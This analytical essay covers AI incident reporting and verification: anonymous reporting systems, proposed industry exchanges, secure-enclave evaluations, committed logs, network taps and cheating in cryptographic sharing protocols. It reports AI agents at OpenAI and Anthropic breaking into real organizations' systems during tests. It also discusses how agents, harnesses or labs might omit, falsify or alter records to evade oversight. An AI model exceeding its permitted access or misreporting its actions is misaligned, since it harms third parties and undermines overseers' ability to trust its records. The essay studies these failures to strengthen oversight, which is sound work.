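The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had taken in over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. When the total was 1.4 million, NASA stated that it had never breached a reporter's identity. That is the agency's own account, but the growth in reports suggests that pilots believe it. Pilots also seem to have reasons to report besides the waiver, since about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, according to AOPA's article.

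A trustworthy intermediary may still not be enough. NASA runs similar systems for aviation and railroads, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of some 800 American railroad companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought the system ineffective. Since both industries had the same intermediary, something else must explain the difference. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example, partly because AI companies compete in ways that discourage disclosure and partly because the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

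### Two exchanges for AI companies

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), modeled on NASA's system. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises that no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings.

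Under the draft, members would report some near misses and any incident in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An incident would still count if the agent believed it was in a simulation. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which the state laws arguably miss, would clearly be covered.

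The deadlines are tight:

- Members tell affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure.
- They send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They report on their fixes within 90 days.

SAFE copies the neutrality of NASA's reporting system but omits much of what makes pilots willing to report. It has no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose damaging details. NASA destroys the original report, whereas SAFE's members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and credentials. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent, which monitors everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. That comparison fits accident investigation better than NASA's system, which excludes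 accidents and relies on written reports. A closer model may be the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part.

SAFE also lacks the companies it most needs. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped tests and hacked other organizations, were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the proposal. The alliance has since moved permanently to the Linux Foundation (2026), but the move does not by itself make either company a member.

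Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* gives some details of the members' information-sharing agreement. Members share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. They may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or detecting attacks. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements at member firms but describes none of them, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing achieved.

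| | NASA's system | SAFE (draft) | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual workers | Companies, researchers and others | Six member companies |
| Protection for the sender | Waiver of penalties, under four conditions | Confidential first report, no safe harbor | Limits on how members use the information |
| Government's role | The FAA pays and waives penalties | Observer | None yet |
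| Started | 1976 | Proposed August 2026 | March 2025 |

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. This is sensible, but it means that a developer's rivals may learn about a failure that the regulator never hears about.

### What a regulator loses without a name

A regulator that knows who filed a report can ask them questions about it. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make further investigation impossible. Chaum's signed follow-up messages would solve part of this problem, but the regulator still could not interview the engineer on duty or inspect the test environment.

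Knowing which company filed a report also makes enforcement possible, and enforcement seems to change how companies behave. Wei and Heim describe a study by Kesari in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. Anonymous reports could hardly deter companies in this way.

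The regulator would also want to know whether one company keeps failing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two other incidents at OpenAI, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and one in June involving a breach of an Australian government health portal. With the break-in at Hugging Face, that makes three in three months. A regulator with three anonymous reports could not have told whether three companies had each made one mistake or one company had made three, which would call for a very different response. Even NASA's system allows for this distinction, since the FAA waives penalties only for people with a clean five-year record.

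Cryptography can recover some of this information. A linkable ring signature, for example, shows that two reports came from the same member of a group without revealing which one. But each linked report gives readers another clue to the sender's identity.

Most of these objections apply to anonymous companies and not to anonymous employees. An engineer who reports that her lab hid an incident can name the lab and conceal only herself. The regulator can then question the company, examine its logs and add the incident to the company's record. The engineer has more to lose than the company, because it can fire her. She may also be one of hundreds of people who could have written the report, which makes her harder to identify. Wei and Heim find that fear of reprisal is a main reason individuals stay silent, and that it persists even where reporting is anonymous. In their case studies, most of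 the mandatory systems for companies are open or confidential rather than anonymous.

Aviation makes a similar distinction. Pilots and mechanics report to NASA, but a company that wants to disclose its own violation reports to the regulator, through the program described in FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). NASA's system would not suit the engineer either. Hooey stresses that it is not a whistleblowing system, and its analysts would delete the name of the engineer's lab, which she wants the regulator to know.

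### Why rivals use a go-between

Developers that discuss accidents with each other directly also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or, usually, limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns and would probably survive this test.

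A report of an accident with an unreleased model could also reveal what the model can do and when it will go on sale. Felstead warns that sharing release dates or pricing plans could help rivals coordinate, even without a formal agreement.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for slower AI development as an illegal agreement. The suit concerns output rather than incident reports, so it does little to clarify whether companies can lawfully share such reports. But because it draws on public statements, it may make the companies' lawyers more wary of private weekly calls about accidents.

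The usual answer is for a third party to collect the data and release only totals or general lessons. American antitrust agencies set out conditions for this in 1996, in health care guidance that other industries came to rely on. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, none of which contributed more than 25 percent. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection from antitrust action, but a careful lawyer would still look for them. Five AI labs would only just be enough, and one lab with a bad quarter could exceed the 25 percent limit. Three-month-old data would be too old to serve as an early warning.

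A secure sum gives the same totals as a trusted intermediary without requiring a third party to hold the raw figures. Neither method makes every kind of cooperation lawful. Felstead discusses a proposal in which one auditor tests every lab's models and all the labs promise to pause certain work if any model fails. A court might still treat that promise as a joint limit on output, even though the labs never speak to each other. An intermediary that passes on a warning and lets each lab decide how to respond is legally much safer.

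### Testing a model that the evaluator can't see

Some secrets are too valuable to show even to a trusted auditor. A developer usually won't hand over its model's weights. An outside evaluator may not want to hand over its test questions, because the developer could train on them, perhaps by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

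One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that encrypts its memory and can attest which software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the results. Anyone can compare the hashes in this signed statement, called an attestation, with those of the software they expected. The chip also creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory and destroys that key when the enclave stops.

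Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model from Google DeepMind. Their method has six steps:

1. The two sides prepare their material. Google supplied the model's weights and the code that runs it. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used prompts from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
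2. One side starts the enclave, in this case on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number and receives an attestation that includes it, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. Each side checks the hashes before it sends anything secret.
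4. Both sides upload their code and data through encrypted connections. They can write the code beforehand using mock versions of each other's material.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. A side may black out secret parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
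6. The enclave runs the model on the prompts, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The design releases only aggregate scores to the evaluator, but in this trial AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to an Nvidia figure that Trask and colleagues cite, the enclave slows computation by less than 5 percent. A zero-knowledge proof of the same computation would take many times longer than the computation itself.

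*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot that tested the procedure without real secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, ran it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. The enclave needed 71 seconds of that to load the material, run the computation and return the results. Both groups of researchers conclude that the slow part is getting two organizations to agree on code, which a faster chip won't speed up.

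### Whom the evaluator still has to trust

An enclave still requires trust. The evaluator has to believe that the chip maker protects the secrets in its chips and its certification keys, that its closed firmware works as described, and that it won't collude with the cloud provider. The evaluator also has to believe that the software inside the enclave has no flaw that could leak data. If all this holds, the cloud provider can't read the data or secretly run a different program.

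In the 2026 pilot, AVERI had to trust more than that, and most of the extra trust went to Google:

| What the evaluator relies on | In the full design | In the 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Doesn't collude with the chip maker | The same, but the provider was Google, which also owned the model |
| Check of the attestation | Each side does its own | Google's services signed and verified it |
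| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash | Open source, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact build |
| Code that runs the model | Visible, or limited to approved functions | Partly proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it |

Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. The 2024 pilot used a less realistic model but divided trust better, because the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft owned neither the model nor the test.

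The assumption about collusion may also be too generous. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use an attack called TEE.fail to extract an Intel processor's attestation keys with less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel does not intend its chips to resist this kind of attack. A cloud provider has physical access to its own servers, so it might be able to fake an attestation without the chip maker's help. Google had strong reasons not to try this on a benchmark. The pilot is therefore good evidence that two organizations can make the procedure work, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a developer determined to see the questions.

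Enclaves could handle incident reports too. Several labs could upload their logs to an enclave, approve a short program that counts incidents by type, and receive only the totals. The logs would first need to be in a common format. *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two partners have developed TRACE, an open standard for evidence of what AI agents do as they run. TRACE could help with the format, but the totals would still depend on what the labs chose to upload.

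### Breach, subpoena and capture

People who prefer cryptography reply that an intermediary's good behavior now doesn't guarantee that it will stay trustworthy. Hackers can break into it, a court can order it to hand over the information it holds, and the industry it serves can gain influence over it.

NASA's best defense against thieves and plaintiffs is that its analysts soon destroy the original report, which leaves no name to find. SAFE would be more exposed, because investigators need the detailed evidence that its members must preserve. If SAFE held copies of that evidence, it would have a collection of working attacks, and the draft gives members no special protection if someone sues to see their reports.

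Capture is harder to prevent. NASA bars its analysts from also working for the FAA, an airline or a similar organization, but AI has few experts who don't work for a developer, hope to, or own shares in one. Wei and Heim add that the FAA built its voluntary programs on close cooperation with airlines, and that a similar relationship with AI companies might raise fears of capture.

These are real weaknesses, but cryptography has its own, as the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December show. For a written account of an accident, having an expert who can call the sender back seems worth the risk of trusting an intermediary, if the intermediary destroys the names quickly and the law protects it from subpoenas until then. The labs don't need to take that risk for incident counts, because they can split the job between two intermediaries.

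Suppose that three labs had 3, 2 and 0 incidents, and that all numbers wrap around at 100. Each lab sends a random number to a state agency and a second number to a university, chosen so that the two add up to its true count.

| | Sent to the agency | Sent to the university | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 61 | 42 | 3 |
| Lab 2 | 15 | 87 | 2 |
| Lab 3 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 146, which wraps to 46 | 159, which wraps to 59 | 5 |

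The agency publishes 46 and the university 59. The sum is 105, which wraps around to 5. The labs share no keys, and if one of them sends nothing, the total is still correct for the rest. A hacker who broke into the agency would find only random numbers, and so would a court that subpoenaed the university. A court with power over both could still order them to combine what they hold, unless they had already deleted it.

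## Whether the committed record is true and complete

When an agency and a university add up three labs' hidden counts, the total is right only if each lab counted honestly. Commitments have the same weakness, because they prevent a lab from changing a record later but don't show that the record was right when the lab wrote it.

Supporters of the three approaches first disagree over whether the committed record is true and complete. A developer that proves compliance from its own log asks the regulator to trust the log. The regulator must also trust an anonymous report, which is harder to follow up. An auditor or investigator can at least look for evidence missing from the log, if the company gives them access.

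Financial auditors have long distinguished between occurrence, whether the events recorded in a set of accounts happened, and completeness, whether every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies this distinction to companies' claims about their AI systems.

### Four ways an unaltered log can mislead

The lab in the earlier example committed to its safety log on the night of March 3, after an agent in one of that day's tests reached an outside server. The log could mislead a regulator about this in four ways.

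The lab may have written a false entry, for example that the agent stayed inside its test environment. The hashes will still match, because they confirm only that the lab wrote exactly those words.

The lab may have omitted the entry and committed to the other seven. Checking the tree will not reveal the omission, because the tree covers only the entries the lab put into it.

The lab's engineers may work from a full log that mentions the outside server, while the lab commits to a different log for the regulator that leaves the server out. The lab could even publish a root for each log and later open whichever suits it. A rule that each lab may post only one numbered root per day, on a single public register, would prevent that, but a lab could still keep a private log that it never commits to.

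Finally, the lab's staff may not have noticed that the agent had reached the server. In that case, they wrote accurate entries about everything they knew, and penalties for false statements would not help because nobody lied.

No cryptographic check of the log alone can detect an omission. If an agent sends eight emails in a month but its log lists only seven, the signatures, hashes and published roots are identical to those for a month in which it sent only those seven. Any test that uses only these must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this kind in a formal model. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that protects AI agents' logs with hash chains, Merkle trees and a public blockchain, and it lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event reaches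 it.

Showing that a claim is false is much easier than showing that it is true. Zhao and colleagues give the invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in a chat window, and the firm's mail gateway recorded its delivery, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete for the period, this one email contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email that left the gateway with an approval. If the auditor can neither contradict nor support the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. A regulator can therefore show that a lab's statement is false with one good document from outside the lab, but can't establish that nothing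 is missing from the lab's documents alone.

### Intrusions that Anthropic found months later

Two days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It announced the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April.

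The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, Claude did have access, and neither company knew. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either.

If Anthropic had committed to its incident log every night since April, every commitment would have opened correctly, but the log would have contained nothing about these intrusions. The deadlines in the reporting laws would not have helped, since they start only when a developer discovers an incident or reasonably believes that one occurred.

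The transcripts of the test runs contained the evidence, and once Anthropic looked, it identified all three incidents by the next day. Developers therefore have good reason to commit to raw transcripts as well as to an incident log, which contains only what someone noticed and thought worth writing down. A commitment made in April would have proved in July that nobody had edited the transcripts in between, but it would not have made anyone read them sooner. Anthropic concluded that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

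Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. That seems right for Anthropic but is less convincing for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and disclosed it first.

Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organizations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. These organizations would still need to obtain evidence, and the recent investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of how they might do so.

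### Where METR's evidence came from

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is probably the most detailed outside account of an incident at an AI developer. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data from OpenAI, which supplied it.

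OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". The search was reasonable, but the investigators could not directly see what it had missed. They did have a second record, a copy of the messages that the agents had posted on a shared board. They drew 100 of these messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the first set held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

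OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for runs that had used the message board. METR had proposed a similar method. When the investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more. METR estimates that its final data covered a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI chose the first set in bad faith. But if the investigators had received only the transcripts, they could not have measured how much was missing. They also had to rely on OpenAI, or on their own reconstruction, for several other things:

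| Question | What METR had to go on |
|---|---|
| Were the transcripts unredacted? | OpenAI's word; METR noticed no sign of redaction |
| Did METR miss anything critical between June 26 and July 6? | OpenAI's word that it did not; METR saw one transcript from before July 6 |
| When did each action happen? | METR's own estimates, which it checked against 20 exact times from OpenAI |
| Had agents altered or deleted records? | METR found no large-scale changes but could not rule them out |
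| How would the main model behave in new tests? | Nothing, because METR could not query it |

METR also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol making a number of errors and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. METR also acknowledged that in its drafting and redaction decisions it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

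Commitments could have replaced some of this trust. If OpenAI had published a root for all its test transcripts every night in July, METR could have checked that the files it received were the ones OpenAI had stored at the time. If the root had covered a numbered list of runs, METR could also have drawn its own random sample from that list. It would still have needed another record to check whether the list was complete and whether the transcripts were accurate when OpenAI stored them.

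### Committing on a fixed schedule

A lab that published a commitment only after an incident would reveal that something had happened, so it can instead publish at fixed intervals, whether or not it has anything to record. In one version, the lab keeps a private log that it can add to but not edit, and publishes a short signed value every 50 milliseconds. Outsiders can't tell how long the log is or whether it has grown. If the lab later needs to disclose an incident, it reveals the relevant entry with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry was in the log at the time and that the lab has only ever added to the log.

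At 20 values a second, the lab would publish about 1.7 million a day. At 96 bytes each, they would total about 166 megabytes, which is manageable but far more than a reporting law requires. When deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, one commitment an hour would be enough.

Frequent commitments help mainly by giving the lab less time to decide what to hide. Suppose a lab's agents attack another company on a Saturday and the victim announces the breach on Thursday. A lab that commits to its log once a month can wait to see whether anyone notices before it decides what to write, but one that commits every hour has to decide soon after its staff learn of the attack. If the entry is missing when the victim announces the breach, the lab either failed to notice the attack or left it out. The schedule can't reveal an omission if no outside evidence of the event appears.

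Frequent commitments may also leak information through their number and timing. If a lab published one hash for each agent it ran, rivals could count the agents and see how fast the lab's use of AI labor was growing. They could also see whether activity fell at night, which would suggest how closely human employees had to supervise the agents. The lab can prevent this by publishing a single value at each interval, or by adding hashes of random strings to hide the true number.

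Opening an entry could still leak some information. A proof with 20 neighboring hashes shows that the tree has room for about a million entries, so the lab would have to pad every tree to the same size. A cautious security team might reasonably worry about leaks it can't foresee and think it safer to publish less, which is another reason to prefer hourly commitments to 20 a second. The team might also worry that the archive of commitments would become a valuable target if someone broke the hash function, but long random numbers make that danger much smaller.

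### A record that the system does not write

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes requests to the model and carries out its actions. The harness usually also writes the record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (2026) considers a harness that may omit, invent or alter entries and proposes checking its record against a second one, called the ledger.

The harness can't do anything useful without calling the model, so a separate process on the model's side, which the harness doesn't control, logs every request and reply in a ledger. The ledger's rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Software then compares the harness's own record with the ledger. Entries missing from the harness's record are omissions, and entries found only there are fabrications or rewrites.

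The automatic comparison is essential because readers who received the ledger without it answered questions about a run no better than before. Most of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own words. The ledger can prove that the agent produced those words, but not that they were true. If an agent falsely told its developer that a test had gone well, the same false statement would appear in both records.

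METR successfully traced messages to transcripts, which was a comparison of the same general kind, but OpenAI supplied both sets of data. A ledger outside the agent's control may still be controlled by the company that runs the agent. Such a ledger would protect a developer from being misled by its own software, but a regulator also has to consider that the developer might mislead it. To guard against that, the regulator needs evidence from a party the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider, a software registry or the company that the agents attacked.

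### Taps on the network

Events inside a developer's own data center may have no outside witness, so some researchers propose to install one. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design based on network taps. These are simple devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The paper has in mind an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China, neither of which would trust the other's chips or software. It works like this:

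1. The taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. They hash everything that crosses, without interpreting the contents.
2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The developer sees the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the taps are sending nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch contained.
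4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data center.
5. Each side has its own computer there, and a third party may have one too. The computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the AI calculation and look for signs that it broke the rules. They release a short verdict only if they agree.

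This is a stronger check than commitments to a log that the developer writes itself. Even if the lab left the outside server out of its log on March 3, the tap would still have hashed the traffic to that server. If the lab could not produce data that matched the hashes, it would fail the check. If nobody recognized an incident at the time, investigators could search the stored traffic years later with better software.

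The developer could still label a harmful task as harmless. The sealed computers would have to detect this from the content, which is much harder than comparing hashes. Comparing hashes would also miss a model that did something harmful through permitted channels, because its traffic would match its hashes.

The design also needs guards, cameras and inspectors to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in the paper. The system would be excessive for California's Office of Emergency Services, which only wants to know whether a company has reported its incidents.

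A smaller version might suit closed test environments. If a cable is supposed to carry no traffic to the internet, a single hash from a tap on it would be a warning that people could act on without reading any secrets. But someone has to know where to put the tap. Anthropic and Irregular did not know that their test machines had a working connection, so they might have left it untapped.

### What 300 random checks can find

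A regulator can check a random sample of records, as an auditor would check a sample of training steps. If 1 percent of a lab's records are false and the checker always recognizes a false one, 300 checks have about a 95.1 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99^300).

The size of the log hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well on a million records as on a billion. The share of false records matters a great deal:

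| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | 95.1% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The first two rows match the figures in Cankaya's appendix on sampling, and the last follows from the same formula. If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the records are false. That may be good enough for a rule about a lab's day-to-day computer use.

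Random checking is nearly useless for detecting a false record of a single decisive event. If only one of a million records describes an agent's escape, and the lab has falsified that record, 300 checks have a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, the regulator would have to check 950,000 records.

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved a real intrusion. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3 percent chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95 percent, Anthropic would have had to review about 55,000 runs. For a 95 percent chance of finding all three incidents, it would have needed about 137,000, nearly all of them. Searching every run for signs of internet access was therefore the right method. A regulator that wants to find rare incidents should ask for a search of all the committed transcripts, under a rule it understands,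 and use random checks only for common violations.

The calculation also assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. If the checker recognizes only half of the false records it sees, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent. If it wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000, then 300 checks of an honest lab will raise at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a dishonest developer could hide among these false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya agrees that the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it, and that both sides would need an agreed procedure for telling a fault from a deliberate violation, but the paper doesn't supply one.

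Sampling the committed records cannot reveal an entry the lab left out or a model it trained on machines without taps, however many records the regulator checks. Another reader made this point about secret data centers and argued that the verifier would first need a trustworthy way to track AI chips. Cankaya conceded that the design does not cover data centers the verifier doesn't know about, and considers finding them more of a political problem than a technical one.

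## Whether rival firms would follow the protocol

The cryptographers in Chaum's dinner story respect each other and all want the right answer. The accuracy of the protocol's result depends on this goodwill, though the participants' anonymity does not. AI labs sell competing products, and a lab with an accurate log could still gain by misusing the channel it shares with its rivals.

A lab could jam a round by announcing random bits. If lab 2 sends a 2,000-byte report and lab 3 adds 2,000 random bytes, everyone receives noise. *Dining Cryptographers Revisited* (Golle and Juels, 2004) points out that the protocol's privacy then protects the jammer, because a random announcement looks just like an honest one. A lab might jam a round if it expected reports to lead to stricter rules. Chaum concedes that in one sense the problem has no solution, since a member can also clog the channel by sending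 messages all the time.

A lab could file a false report. For example, it could warn that agents can escape through a flaw in a tool that every lab uses. Its rivals might stop testing for a week to look for the flaw, while the sender, knowing there isn't one, carries on. A lab could also invent a serious incident to prompt regulators to scrutinize the whole industry. That would hurt the sender too, so it makes sense only for a lab that can bear the scrutiny better than its rivals, perhaps because one of them is about to release a model.

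Staying silent is probably the most likely form of cheating. A lab can take part in every round, receive every warning and never report its own incidents. Its announcements look the same as those of a lab with no incidents.

Two of the three labs could also expose the third by comparing their own inputs with the combined result. Both would follow the protocol exactly, so the third lab would never find out. In a group of five, four labs would have to cooperate to expose the fifth, and each would have to believe what the other three told it about their own incidents.

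Finally, a lab could refuse to join. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) models an industry with a few firms that each have private evidence about demand and decide how much of it to reveal before setting output. In the only equilibrium, no firm reveals anything. *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* (Kirby, 1988) models exchanges in which a firm must share in order to receive. If costs rise steeply enough with output, sharing is then an equilibrium that the firms prefer to secrecy, and consumers also gain.

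Both models concern demand rather than accidents, but the labs could easily copy Kirby's condition by encrypting each report so that only those that took part in the round can read it. Labs outside the group, which may be the least careful ones, would then get no warning. Even with such a rule, the lab with the best monitoring might stay away because it would contribute the most and learn the least. *Sharing Information with Competitors* (Branzei, 2018) examines whether joint computations can reward members only with information and still attract those with the best data.

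### The lab that speaks last

In the three-lab round described earlier, lab 2 had an incident and all three labs announced 1. Suppose labs 1 and 2 announce first. Lab 3 sees their two 1s and knows that its own keys also give 1, so it can work out before anyone else that the result will be 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1 and that one of its rivals had an incident.

Lab 3 can now announce 0 instead. The combined result becomes 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0, and lab 1 and the regulator conclude that no lab had an incident. Lab 2 notices that its report is missing from the result, but the same thing happens when two labs report at once, so it can't be sure that anyone cheated.

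The advantage is greater when the labs send text. Lab 3 can read lab 2's whole report before announcing anything, and then garble the report or replace it with another. Waidner and Pfitzmann (1989), in *The Dining Cryptographers in the Disco*, note that a member in this position can pick out the sensitive messages and spoil only those.

Chaum's remedy is for every lab to commit to its announcement before any lab reveals one. The labs post their commitments on the public register and open them only once all three are there.

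Lab 3 now has to choose between 0 and 1 before it knows what the other two will announce. After they open their commitments, it can still refuse to open its own, which would let it learn the result and keep it from them. *Accountable Anonymous Group Messaging* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford, 2010) discusses this case and leaves it to the other members to repeat the round without the one that refused. The other labs can see who refused, so a lab can't do it often.

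Halpern and Teague studied parties who each want to learn a result and prefer that as few others as possible learn it. They proved that no procedure with a fixed running time can get such parties to compute something together, because nobody gains by taking a step that everyone knows is the last. Randomized procedures can work. If labs can't tell whether the current round is a rehearsal or the real one, a lab that withholds its information may end the exchange before learning anything.

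Commitments do not stop a lab from lying from the start. Suppose lab 3 had no incident but commits to 0 when its keys give 1. This flips the combined result, whatever the other labs do. Lab 3 can flip it back to learn the correct answer, while everyone else gets the wrong one. Because the keys are random, the others have no reason to find a 0 from lab 3 suspicious.

### Which questions rivals would answer honestly

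The trick works because Chaum's protocol reveals only whether the number of reports is odd or even (its parity). Shoham and Tennenholtz's *Non-cooperative computation* (2005) shows exactly which yes-or-no functions self-interested parties would compute honestly.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, each party holds one private bit and reports it, truthfully or falsely, to a trusted center. The center applies a publicly known function to the reported bits and announces the answer to everyone. Each party wants above all to know the correct answer, and secondarily wants at least one other party to get it wrong. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the full sequence to publish a correct paper, but would prefer to be its only author.

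A function passes the test if honesty is every party's best choice as long as the others are honest. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that it passes exactly when it has neither of these defects:

- **Reversible:** changing one particular party's bit always changes the answer. That party can lie and then reverse the result.
- **Dominated:** one value of a party's bit settles the answer by itself, while the other value could lead to a different answer. A party with the decisive value already knows the answer, so it can lie without risk.

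No other defect matters, because a party that lies about its bit can do only three things with the center's answer. It can reverse the answer, which is always right only if the function is reversible. It can ignore the answer and rely on its own bit, which is always right only if that bit alone determined the answer. Or it can accept the answer, which is always right only if its bit made no difference, and in that case the lie misleads nobody.

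In the table, lab 1 had an incident but tells the center that it did not. Each cell gives the announced answer and then the true one.

| Question | No other lab had an incident | One other lab did | Both others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of incidents odd? | No; truly yes | Yes; truly no | No; truly yes |
| Did anyone have an incident? | No; truly yes | Yes; truly yes | Yes; truly yes |
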